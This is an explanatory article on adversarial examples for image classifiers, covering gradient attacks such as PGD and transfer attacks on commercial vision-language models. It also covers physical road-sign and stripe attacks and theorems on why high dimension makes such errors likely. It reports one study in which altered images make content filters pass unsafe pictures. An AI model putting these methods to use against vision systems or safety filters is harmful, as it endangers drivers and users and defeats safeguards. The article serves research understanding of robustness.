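# Adversarial examples and the lack of formal specifications for perceptual categories

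## Images, classifiers and formal specifications

An adversarial example is an input deliberately built to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which are programs that name what a picture shows. For these, the input is usually an ordinary photograph with a change too small for a person to notice. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (2019), Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind gave a typical case. They took a photograph that a neural network labelled as a three-toed sloth with more than 99% confidence and added a carefully calculated pattern of noise. The network labelled the result as a race car, again with more than 99% confidence. No pixel had changed by more than 0.0078 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness).

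Anyone who looks at the second picture sees a sloth, so the network's answer is plainly a mistake, but it is much harder to describe that mistake in terms a computer could check. To prove a program correct, engineers first specify mathematically which outputs are right for which inputs. Nobody has done this for "sloth", "cat" or "pedestrian". These are perceptual categories, meaning classes that people recognise by looking but cannot fully define.

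### Pictures as lists of numbers

A digital colour image stores three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Researchers usually divide these numbers by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. The sloth's 0.0078 is therefore 2/255, or two steps on the original scale. Listing an image's numbers in a fixed order gives a vector, which represents the image as a single point in a space with one dimension for each number.

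Most of the experiments use images from three datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, so each image is a list of 784 numbers. CIFAR-10, which Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton compiled, has 60,000 colour images in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and researchers mostly use a version with 1,000 classes. A standard input is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, or 150,528 numbers.

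A classifier is a function f that maps such a list to a set of scores, one for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. A last step called softmax usually turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The "99% confidence" in the sloth example is one of these numbers, and a network that produces it is not guaranteed to be right 99 times in 100.

A long calculation turns the list into the scores, using adjustable numbers called weights. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described a network, later known as AlexNet, with 60 million weights. They trained it on 1.3 million photographs, and its top answer was wrong on 39.7% of the test images, a considerably lower error rate than that of any earlier system. No one could choose 60 million weights by hand, so a training procedure has to find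 them.

Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's answer is on a labelled example. The common choice for classifiers, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the confidence that the network gives to the correct class. At 99% confidence in the right class the loss is about 0.01, and at 1% it is about 4.6. Averaged over m labelled images, with xᵢ for the i-th image, yᵢ for its label and w for the weights, the quantity to reduce is

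L(w) = (1/m) Σᵢ ℓ(w, (xᵢ, yᵢ)),

often with an added term that penalises complicated solutions. To reduce it, the training program computes the gradient, a list of slopes with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. The program moves every weight a little way against its slope and repeats this many thousands of times. At no point does anyone supply a definition of a sloth. All that the procedure has to go on is a pile of pictures to which people have attached the word.

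The same calculus works when the weights are fixed and the image varies. The gradient then has one entry per pixel value, and most methods for building adversarial examples use it to decide which values to raise and which to lower. They try to push the image across a decision boundary, the set of images for which two classes tie for the highest score. For example, the network might classify images on one side as "sloth" and those on the other as "race car". An adversarial example is an image on the wrong side of the boundary that is very close to an ordinary photograph on the correct side.

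### Norm balls and two kinds of accuracy

The usual measure of how close two images are is L∞ distance, the largest change to any single pixel value. If x is the original image and δ is the perturbation, the list of changes added to it, then the norm ball of radius ε around x is the set of all images x + δ in which no entry of δ exceeds ε in size. Under this measure the "ball" is a cube, because each pixel value can change by up to ε regardless of the others. Other measures include L2 distance, which is the ordinary straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and L1 distance, which is the sum of the sizes of the changes.

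For CIFAR-10 the customary radius is ε = 8/255. Inside the ball, a pixel with red at 120, green at 64 and blue at 200 can have any red value from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72 and blue from 192 to 208, a shift in shade that few people would see. But all 3,072 numbers in the image can change independently, and each has 17 possible whole-number values unless it is near the end of the scale. The ball around one small photograph therefore contains roughly 10^3,780 different images, too many to check one at a time.

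Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) define robust accuracy as the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation in an allowed set. They note that computing this exactly is NP-hard when the set is a norm ball, even for networks with a single layer, so the running time of every known exact method grows explosively with the size of the problem. In practice, researchers attack the model and count the images it still classifies correctly. Because a better attack might find errors that this one missed, the published figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Methods that prove the absence of errors give a lower bound, which is often well below the true value.

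A model's robustness score depends on the attacks used to test it. The RobustBench leaderboard runs the same package of four attacks, AutoAttack, on every CIFAR-10 model submitted. One model scored 75.28% on the package, but a further attack, adapted to that model, lowered the same model's score to 73.10%.

The leaderboard also lists a network trained in the ordinary way, without any attempt at robustness, which has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0% at 8/255. In the version stored in April 2026, the top-ranked model, trained to resist such changes, reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found that 98 robust models from the leaderboard averaged 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of unaltered images right. People who work on these attacks treat the norm ball as a toy problem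 to solve before harder ones, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call even this problem "largely unsolved to this day".

Robust accuracy counts a changed answer as an error, which is fair only if every image in the ball belongs to the same class as the photograph at its centre. This assumption rests on human judgement, since no theorem establishes it. Croce and colleagues took their radii from earlier work, where researchers had chosen them to be small enough that the true label should stay the same. For 8/255, that judgement seems safe for nearly all photographs.

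### The discovery

Deliberate attacks on classifiers predate deep learning. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, complain that many papers date the field from 2014, and they trace it back to work on spam filters in 2004. That year Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a filter while leaving the message readable. Those filters were linear, meaning that they gave each word a weight and added up the weights. A spammer could therefore get a message through by adding enough words typical of legitimate mail.

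*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) went beyond linear filters. Its method follows the gradient of the classifier's score, so it applies to any classifier whose score has a gradient, including neural networks. One target was a detector that identified malicious PDF files by counting keywords. Removing a keyword tends to break the file, so the attacker could only add keywords. Adding between five and ten got almost any malicious file past a linear detector. Neural networks were harder to evade at first because their scores were nearly flat over large regions, which left the method no slope to follow. The attack succeeded against them when it also steered the search towards files that resembled legitimate ones. The paper also includes a small demonstration on MNIST, in which a linear classifier accepts an altered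 "3" as a "7" although the image looks very little like a 7.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) brought the problem to wide attention by showing that tiny changes to an image can make deep object-recognition networks mislabel it. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, and found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. They had expected, as most of their colleagues would have, that a network that does well on photographs it has never seen would also be stable under tiny changes to them, because a tiny change cannot turn one kind of object into another. With AlexNet, they altered a set of correctly recognised photographs so that the network labelled them "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two steps out of 255. They named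 such inputs "adversarial examples".

In the paper's MNIST experiments, the network still classified 51% of digits correctly under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced its accuracy to 0%. These networks are therefore not simply fragile. The damage depends far more on the direction of the change in pixels than on its size, and random testing will almost never find the harmful directions. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) accordingly describes the perturbations as "small but intentionally worst-case".

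### What a formal specification is

Software engineers have long known the limits of testing a program on examples. Goodfellow and Papernot, in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." A tester who finds n failures knows that there are at least n, but someone responsible for security wants to know that there are at most n. That requires verification, a convincing argument that covers a whole range of inputs at once. The strictest form is formal verification, in which the argument is a mathematical proof.

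A proof needs an exact statement to prove, and that statement is the formal specification. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the standard shape, with x for the input and y for the output:

for all x and y, if P(x) then Q(x, y).

P defines which inputs the specification covers, and Q defines what must then be true of the output. For sorting, let P(x) be "x is a finite list of numbers", and let Q(x, y) be "y is in ascending order and contains exactly the entries of x, each as many times as x does". Given 5, 2, 9, the only output that satisfies Q is 2, 5, 9. The specification is complete, in that it determines the right answer for every finite list of numbers. A machine can also check an output against it without human judgment.

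A specification can also be true but incomplete. Suppose the sorting specification omits the second half of Q and requires only that y be in ascending order. A program that ignores its input and always returns 1, 2, 3 can then be proved to satisfy it. Such a specification is partial, because every correct program meets it but some useless ones do too. The proof is still sound, but it covers less than a reader might suppose.

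*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of the environment it will run in, and the property to prove. The procedure outputs either yes, usually with a proof, or no, usually with a counterexample. It needs a model of the environment because few systems behave well under all conditions. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) gives the example of a device driver, the software through which a computer controls a printer or a disk. The driver's environment is the operating system, and a proof about the driver holds only so far as the model of the operating system is accurate. A sorting program needs almost no environment model. For a classifier that watches the road from a moving car, the model would have to include the streets, the weather and everyone who might walk into view.

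Kohli and colleagues at DeepMind proposed applying this approach to neural networks. They define a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with a system's specification, so labelling the sloth a race car is a bug in the same sense as returning an unsorted list from a sorting program. They set out three tasks. Testing means searching efficiently for inputs on which a network violates the specification. The search must be strong, because many models that looked robust against weak attacks had essentially 0% accuracy against stronger ones. Training means producing networks that both fit the data and satisfy the specification. Proving means showing mathematically that no input covered by the specification leads to a violation.

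All three tasks start from a specification that somebody has already written. For the sloth, it is easy to write part of one by letting P(x) be "x lies within 2/255 of this photograph" and Q be "the answer is sloth". That covers only images close to one photograph, and it relies on a person having looked at the photograph first. A full specification, like the one for sorting, would need a P that is true of exactly those lists of 150,528 numbers that are pictures of sloths. Kohli and colleagues concede that specifications of correct behaviour are often difficult to state precisely, and they offer none for recognising sloths.

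## How a small change to an image is found and why it changes the output

Anyone with a network's weights can calculate the gradient of the loss for an image in one forward and one backward pass. The basic attacks differ mainly in how they use this gradient.

### One step

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the simplest of them, the fast gradient sign method. Write g for the gradient at the original image x. For small changes, the loss behaves almost like a linear function:

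loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The attacker wants this sum to be as large as possible while every entry of δ stays between −ε and +ε. Each term involves a single pixel value, so the attacker can deal with them one at a time, setting δᵢ to +ε where gᵢ is positive and to −ε where it is negative. The adversarial image is then

x + ε · sign(∇loss),

where ∇loss is the gradient and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each entry. The steepness of the slopes drops out. A pixel value that barely affects the loss moves just as far as one that affects it strongly, because L∞ distance records only the largest change and the extra movement costs nothing.

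On MNIST with ε = 0.25, this single step made a small neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. MNIST pixels are nearly all pure black or pure white, so people can still read the digits easily after a change of a quarter of the brightness range. Photographs need much smaller changes. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked Inception v3, a network for ImageNet photographs, on all 50,000 validation images. A single step of 2/255 halved the share it labelled correctly.

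### Many small steps

The gradient describes the loss accurately only near the image at which the program calculated it. Some slopes change sign partway to the edge of the norm ball, and beyond that point a one-step attack moves those pixel values the wrong way. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps and recalculated the gradient after each one. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the version that became standard, projected gradient descent or PGD. (The "descent" is on the negative of the loss, so the attack in fact climbs.) It starts from x, or from a random point in the norm ball, and repeats two operations:

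1. Step: move every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
2. Projection: return any value that has strayed more than ε from its original to the nearest permitted value.

In symbols, with P for the projection and k counting the steps,

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇loss(x⁽ᵏ⁾))).

For example, a pixel might have a red value of 120, with a radius of 8 and steps of 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. If the slope stays positive, four steps bring the value to 128, the edge of the ball. A fifth would take it to 130, and the projection returns it to 128. If changes elsewhere in the image then turn the slope negative, the next step lowers the value to 126, a correction the one-step method cannot make.

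The loss of a deep network has many separate peaks, so a search such as projected gradient descent (PGD) could get stuck on a low one. According to *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023), Madry and colleagues ran PGD from many random starting points and found that it kept reaching peaks of similar height. They argued from this that PGD is the strongest possible attack that relies only on gradients.

### Choosing the wrong answer

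An attack that only raises the loss for the correct class leaves the choice of wrong answer to the network. With 1,000 ImageNet classes, the result may be dull, such as one breed of sled dog mistaken for another. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label t and lowers the loss for that label, so the plus sign in the step becomes a minus:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P(x⁽ᵏ⁾ − α · sign(∇loss for label t)).

Kurakin and colleagues set the target class t to the class to which the network gave the lowest probability for the photograph, which produces errors such as a dog labelled as an aeroplane. This method made the network misclassify most images, even at fairly small radii.

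Untargeted PGD, which only raises the loss for the correct class, can fail even when a network is not robust. When the network's confidence in the correct class is almost exactly 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD with no slope to follow. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), avoids this problem. It looks for the smallest successful change by minimising the size of δ plus a term that measures how far the wrong class's score is below the correct class's. Xu, Evans and Qi explain in *Feature Squeezing* (2017) that this term uses the scores before softmax, where the differences between classes have not yet vanished. The attack defeated defensive distillation, which researchers had proposed as a general-purpose defence.

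Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed how misleading the rounding can be. They divided all the scores of a supposedly robust CIFAR-10 network by a constant, which cannot change any of its answers. The gradients reappeared, and PGD found many more errors. Their AutoAttack package, which the RobustBench leaderboard uses, therefore combines four attacks with different weaknesses. Two are forms of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls and then resume from the best image so far; one uses a loss that rescaling cannot affect. The third looks for the nearest decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 altered images. Croce and Hein ran the package on more than 50 models from 35 papers on defences. In all but two cases it found a lower robust accuracy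 than the paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

### Why so small a change has so large an effect

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that adversarial examples arise because networks behave almost linearly over short distances. Designers build them this way because nearly linear functions are easier to train. But a linear function with enough inputs can be extremely sensitive to small, coordinated changes across those inputs.

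Consider a score that multiplies each of the 150,528 numbers in a standard ImageNet input by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results. An attacker changes every number by 8/255, or about 0.0314, and gives each change the same sign as its weight. Every term then moves the score in the same direction, and the total shift is

150,528 × 0.001 × 0.0314 ≈ 4.7.

Suppose that the signs of the changes are random instead. About half the terms rise and half fall, so they nearly cancel, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

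√150,528 × 0.001 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.01.

Both perturbations change every number by the same amount, but the aligned one has about 388 times the effect. Suppose the score s decides between two classes, with 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) as the confidence in the first. A score of 2.36 gives 91% confidence in the first class. The aligned perturbation can shift that score by about 4.7, to −2.36, which gives 91% confidence in the second class, while the random one typically changes the confidence by about a tenth of a percentage point.

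With n inputs and weights of average size m, the aligned shift is ε·m·n. The shift grows with the number of inputs, while the L∞ distance stays at ε. This explains the early finding that networks tolerate heavy random noise but fail under far smaller adversarial changes. It also explains why a single step works, because for a linear classifier the sign method finds the most damaging change in the ball. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a logistic regression model, which is linear, trained to tell 3s from 7s. The error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% at ε = 0.25.

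Deep networks are only approximately linear. Kurakin and colleagues found that their iterated attack did better than the one-step version at every radius below 48/255, but repeating the step would gain nothing if the loss were linear throughout the norm ball. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the one-step error rate on ImageNet stays between about 63% and 69% from a radius of 2/255 to 32/255, when a linear loss should make it climb steadily.

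Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that a large number of inputs is not enough to make a classifier vulnerable. Other things being equal, the score grows with the number of inputs as fast as the perturbation's effect on it. In the worked example, a shift of 4.7 changes the output only because the unaltered image had a score of 2.36. If all the weights were positive and the average pixel value were 0.5, the unaltered score would be about 75, and a shift of 4.7 would hardly matter. Tanay and Griffin checked this by enlarging MNIST digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplies the number of inputs by more than 50. At both sizes, they needed a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel to make a linear classifier misread 99% of the digits.

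One specially constructed linear problem has no adversarial examples. In each 10,000-pixel image, the left half is random noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. A linear classifier trained on these images learns to ignore the left half. To change the classifier's answer for an image with a black half, an attacker has to lighten that half past mid-grey, and by then a person would change their answer too.

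Tanay and Griffin instead propose that the decision boundary lies too close to the data because it is tilted. Ordinary images occupy only a thin slice of the space of all possible pixel lists, and good accuracy on them constrains the boundary only within that slice. For example, suppose each input consists of two numbers. The first is +1 or −1 and determines the class, and the second is always within 0.001 of zero. A classifier that uses the sign of the first number plus 100 times the second gets every real input right, because the second number contributes at most 0.1. But an attacker can reverse any answer by moving the second number by 0.012, even though the two classes are 2 apart.

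Tanay and Griffin show that, for linear classifiers, this kind of tilting can bring the boundary arbitrarily close to the data with no loss of accuracy. In their experiments, regularisation (a penalty on complicated solutions) reduced the tilting. They did not extend the mathematics to deep networks, so the tilting account is still a conjecture for those networks. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) adds the conjecture that training on adversarial examples removes the tilt.

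Much of the linear account holds despite the objection. It correctly describes how many tiny changes add up once the weights point in a direction along which ordinary images hardly vary, and tilting plausibly explains why training would leave the weights pointing that way. Theorems address the separate question of whether high dimension makes some weakness of this kind unavoidable.

### Transfer

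The gradient methods above need the network's weights, which companies that sell AI models usually keep secret. Attackers can get round this because adversarial images often transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one network also fools others, even networks with a different design or different training images.

The linear account suggests one reason why a perturbation made for one network can also affect another. Networks that learn the same task from similar data may end up with similar weights. In the worked example, if a second network also has weights of size 0.001, and their signs match the first network's at only 60% of the inputs, the perturbation made for the first network still moves the second one's score by (0.6 − 0.4) × 4.7, about 0.94. This is more than 70 times the typical effect of random signs. A later explanation is that different networks learn the same fragile but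 predictive patterns from the data.

The attacker builds the image on a surrogate, a network whose weights are public, and then sends it to the target. How well this works depends heavily on which surrogate and target are paired. One common surrogate is CLIP, a family of networks that match pictures to captions. In *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026), images built on one CLIP network made another fail to find the right caption 84% of the time. Against ALBEF, a matching model with a different architecture, the rate was 32%. An attack that transfers well from one model to another may not transfer equally well in the opposite direction.

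### Attacks on commercial vision-language models

Vision-language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini take images and text and answer in text. They have no fixed list of classes, so an attacker cannot simply push an image towards "race car". The usual method uses a second picture instead. Suppose the source picture shows a parrot and the target picture a bus. A surrogate image encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar lists to pictures of similar things. With E₁ to E_M for a set of such encoders, the attacker searches the norm ball for the δ that maximises

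(1/M) Σᵢ similarity(Eᵢ(source + δ), Eᵢ(target)).

The search is much like projected gradient descent (PGD). If the commercial model's own encoder organises pictures in a similar way, the model will describe the parrot as a bus.

*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, May 2026) and *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, May 2026) measured this on a large scale with almost the same design. Both teams paired 1,000 source photographs with 1,000 unrelated targets and ran 300 steps per pair at a radius of 16/255, twice the customary radius for CIFAR-10. Kurakin and colleagues judged that people see at most slight noise at that size. The commercial model then described the altered source picture and, separately,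 the target. A language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success.

In October, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, 2026) reported a test with only 100 pairs and a lower threshold of 0.3. They covered parts of each picture to see how an open model's description changed, then concentrated the perturbation on the regions that affected the description most.

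| Study | Pairs | Bar for success | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 1,000 | 0.5 | GPT-5.4: 44.5% | Opus 4.6: 76.8% | 3 Flash: 50.8% |
| Wang, Ma and colleagues | 1,000 | 0.5 | GPT-5.4: 60.8% | Claude 4.7: 76.5% | Gemini 3.1: 70.2% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 100 | 0.3 | GPT-5: 93% | Sonnet 4.6: 64% | 3.5 Flash: 81% |

The May results look reliable, because both teams also ran M-Attack, an older method from 2025, against GPT-5.4 and got similar success rates, 23.4% and 23.0%. Comparisons with the October study are much less reliable. Yuan and colleagues found that M-Attack succeeded 42.1% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy got only 9% with the same method and model, despite setting a lower bar for success. They used a different set of surrogate models, which may explain some of the gap. The success rate depends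 as much on the experimental set-up as on the model.

"Success" can also mean a fairly loose match. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy gave each target three keywords. GPT-5's descriptions covered at least one keyword for 88% of the altered images, but all three for only 19%. The automatic judging seems sound, since people who checked 300 cases agreed with it 93.7% of the time.

Newer models remain vulnerable. In *Beyond Random Starts* (November 2026), Shahgir, Khan and colleagues trained a small network to supply a good starting perturbation in place of a random one. Against GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, this added 4.4 percentage points to the success rate of the strongest existing attack, a version of the one Wang, Ma and colleagues published in May. The learned start also reduces the computing needed, since in the main tests 50 steps from it succeeded more often (63.4%) than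 300 steps from a random start (61.6%).

Newer versions of a model are sometimes harder to fool and sometimes easier. OpenAI's models became harder to fool. The attack by Wang, Ma and colleagues worked 92.5% of the time on GPT-4o and 60.8% of the time on GPT-5.4. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), a different attack misled the two smallest GPT-4.1 models in about 69% of cases and their GPT-5 counterparts in 33% and 47%. Claude became easier to fool, with the success rate rising from 69.2% for version 4.6 to 76.5% for version 4.7.

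Letting the model reason before it answers hardly helps. Yuan and colleagues' attack succeeded 44.5% of the time on GPT-5.4 without reasoning and 46.1% with it. On Claude Opus 4.6, the rate fell from 76.8% to 74.0%. They suggest that the error arises when the model encodes the image, so the later reasoning starts from wrong information.

The attacker's main difficulty is finding surrogates that resemble the target. When Yuan and colleagues replaced their three encoders with one, their success rate fell to 6% on GPT-5.4, 23% on Claude and 14% on Gemini. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) likewise says that direct transfer to commercial models is weak because the gap between surrogate and target is wider. Causing any error is also much easier than causing a chosen one. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports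 success on open models in 92% of untargeted attempts and 63% of targeted ones.

*One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) shows that altered images can also bypass a model's safeguards, for instance by making a content filter pass an unsafe picture as safe. Shahgir and colleagues point out that the same perturbations could be useful for protecting photographs of faces from recognition systems or making image CAPTCHAs harder for AI to solve.

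### Printed images, road signs and stripes

A digital attack sets every pixel value exactly, but a camera adds blur, glare and changes of angle, and researchers at first did not know whether adversarial examples would still work when photographed. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone in normal indoor light and gave the cropped photographs to Inception v3. Many of the images still fooled the network, although the attack did not account for the printer or the camera. The phone pointed almost straight at the page, which made the attack easier than it would be in most real scenes.

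Road signs became the most popular target for physical attacks. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving, and describes this as the first such success against a commercial system. The best later test, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), suggests that such results do not generalise well. The team tried published sticker attacks, designed to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph limit, on four car models from best-selling brands. The attacks worked every time against certain functions, but failed completely in 28 of the 30 combinations of sign, attack, surrogate model and car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Poor replication is unlikely to explain the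 difference, because the team's versions did about as well as the originals, or better, on the academic models.

Wang, Xie and colleagues think memory is one major reason. Once one of these cars has recognised a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it has driven past. To hide the sign, an attack therefore has to succeed every time the system checks for signs. Suppose a sticker works on 90% of checks, and the car makes 20 independent checks. The probability that the sign stays hidden throughout is then 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. By contrast, memory helps an attack that makes the car detect a sign that is not there, since one success is enough. If such an attack works on 10% of checks, the probability that it succeeds at least once in 20 is about 88%. When the team rescored earlier hiding attacks to allow for memory, some published success rates of between 50% and 90% fell to 6.6% or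 less.

Depth perception can fail more simply, when a surface has a repeating pattern. Many robots and some vehicles estimate distance with two cameras side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures its shift between them, which is larger for nearer objects. In standard geometry, the distance is f·b/d, where f is the focal length in pixels, b the gap between the cameras and d the shift in pixels. With f = 1,000 and b = 0.12 metres, a shift of 10 pixels means 12 metres. On a striped surface, the software can match a stripe to the next one along because they look alike. If the stripes are 5 pixels apart and this mismatch raises the measured shift to 15 pixels, the software puts the surface at 8 metres.

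*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes an experiment by Sara Rampazzi's group and colleagues at two Japanese universities. They projected a repeating, checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and an autonomous vehicle's perception system estimated that part of that vehicle was closer than it was, by enough to trigger braking. Even a small pattern can have this effect if it is well placed. The researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, AI models and conventional depth algorithms that involve no learning.

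These patterns are visible, so they fall outside any small norm ball around the original scene, and a system could have perfect robust accuracy at 8/255 and still brake for them. An ordinary fence can have the same effect, so no attacker is needed. Rampazzi's group changed the conventional algorithms to recognise repetition and avoid choosing the wrong match, and modified the AI models to respond differently when such patterns appear. The group did not try to fix the problem by training on more examples of bad patterns.

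## Whether high dimension makes adversarial examples unavoidable

The linear and tilting accounts both trace adversarial examples to the way people design or train networks, so a better network might avoid them. But several theorems from 2018 show that, under certain assumptions, every classifier of inputs with thousands of dimensions has adversarial examples. Each theorem assumes something about how images are distributed in the space of all pixel lists, and researchers dispute whether real images are distributed that way.

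### Concentration of measure

The theorems rest on a geometric fact called concentration of measure. In high dimensions, almost all of a space lies very close to any set that occupies a substantial fraction of it.

If the southern half of a sphere of radius 1 is red, extending the red region 0.1 north of the equator raises its share of the surface from 50% to about 55% in three dimensions, but to more than 99.5% in 1,000 dimensions. This is because the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1. With 1,000 coordinates, each square averages 1/1,000, so a typical coordinate is about 0.03 in size. Height above the equator is one of those coordinates, so nearly every point lies within 0.1 of the equator.

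Of all the sets that cover half a sphere, a half-sphere grows the least when one adds every point within a given distance of it. This follows from a classical theorem, the isoperimetric inequality, and it is why the results can cover every classifier. Suppose the region that a classifier does not call "cat" fills at least half of a high-dimensional sphere. Then nearly every point on the sphere is within a short distance of that region, including nearly every point that the classifier does call "cat".

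Much smaller sets are also close to almost every point on the sphere. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the sphere wrong, and all its errors sit in a cap around the north pole, the arrangement that puts them as far as possible from the other points. In n dimensions, the edge of that cap is only about 2.33/√n above the equator, where 2.33 is the number of standard deviations that cuts off the top 1% of a bell curve. In 500 dimensions, the average point is therefore about 0.10 from an error. If errors were 100,000 times rarer, at one point in ten million, 2.33 would become 5.2 and the distance would rise only to 0.23.

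### Two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this on an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. One class consists of the points on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, and the other of the points on a concentric sphere of radius 1.3. Unlike "sloth", these classes are defined exactly, by a point's distance from the centre.

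They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. Then they attacked it with projected gradient descent (PGD), returning each altered point to its own sphere so that its true class could not change. On the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from randomly chosen points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

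Gilmer and colleagues proved that, for any model on this task, the error rate alone limits the average distance from a typical point to the nearest error. Networks of three different designs all came close to this limit, so they could increase that distance much only by making fewer errors.

High dimension did not make errors inevitable, however. A simpler network, suited to the task because it squares weighted sums of its inputs, learned to separate the spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples on them. When trained on only a million points, the same network made no errors on 20 million test points, even though well over half of its 500 effective coefficients were outside the range needed for perfect classification. The errors in these coefficients cancel out on a typical point, but an attacker can search for the rare points where they do not.

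The theorem assumes that the data spread evenly in every direction, which is not true of real images. Handwritten digits vary greatly in a few directions and very little in most others. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of the digits but lies at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from them. A network they trained got 0.7% of digits wrong, and its nearest errors were 1.3 away on average. Geometrically, a network with a similar error rate could therefore have its errors about five times farther away.

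### Images spread through the cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dropped the need for an initial error rate. They treated images as points in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, and assumed that no class is too densely packed anywhere. Let U be the highest density that a class reaches, as a multiple of the density it would have if it filled the cube evenly. Suppose the classifier assigns that class at most half the cube. Then, with probability at least

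1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε),

a random image from the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε. (The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, a slip that Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, corrected.)

If U is 1 and ε is 2, the probability is above 99.9999%. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 numbers, so an L2 distance of 2 typically changes each number by about 1.3 steps out of 255. Almost every photograph would then be vulnerable to an invisible change.

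But the result depends heavily on U. Suppose a class is confined to half of the brightness range for each number. It then fills at most 1/2^150,528 of the cube's volume, so U is at least 2^150,528. With a U that large, the formula guarantees nothing until the typical change reaches about 0.47 per number, nearly half the full range. Real classes are surely confined at least this tightly, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, while a random point in the cube looks like static.

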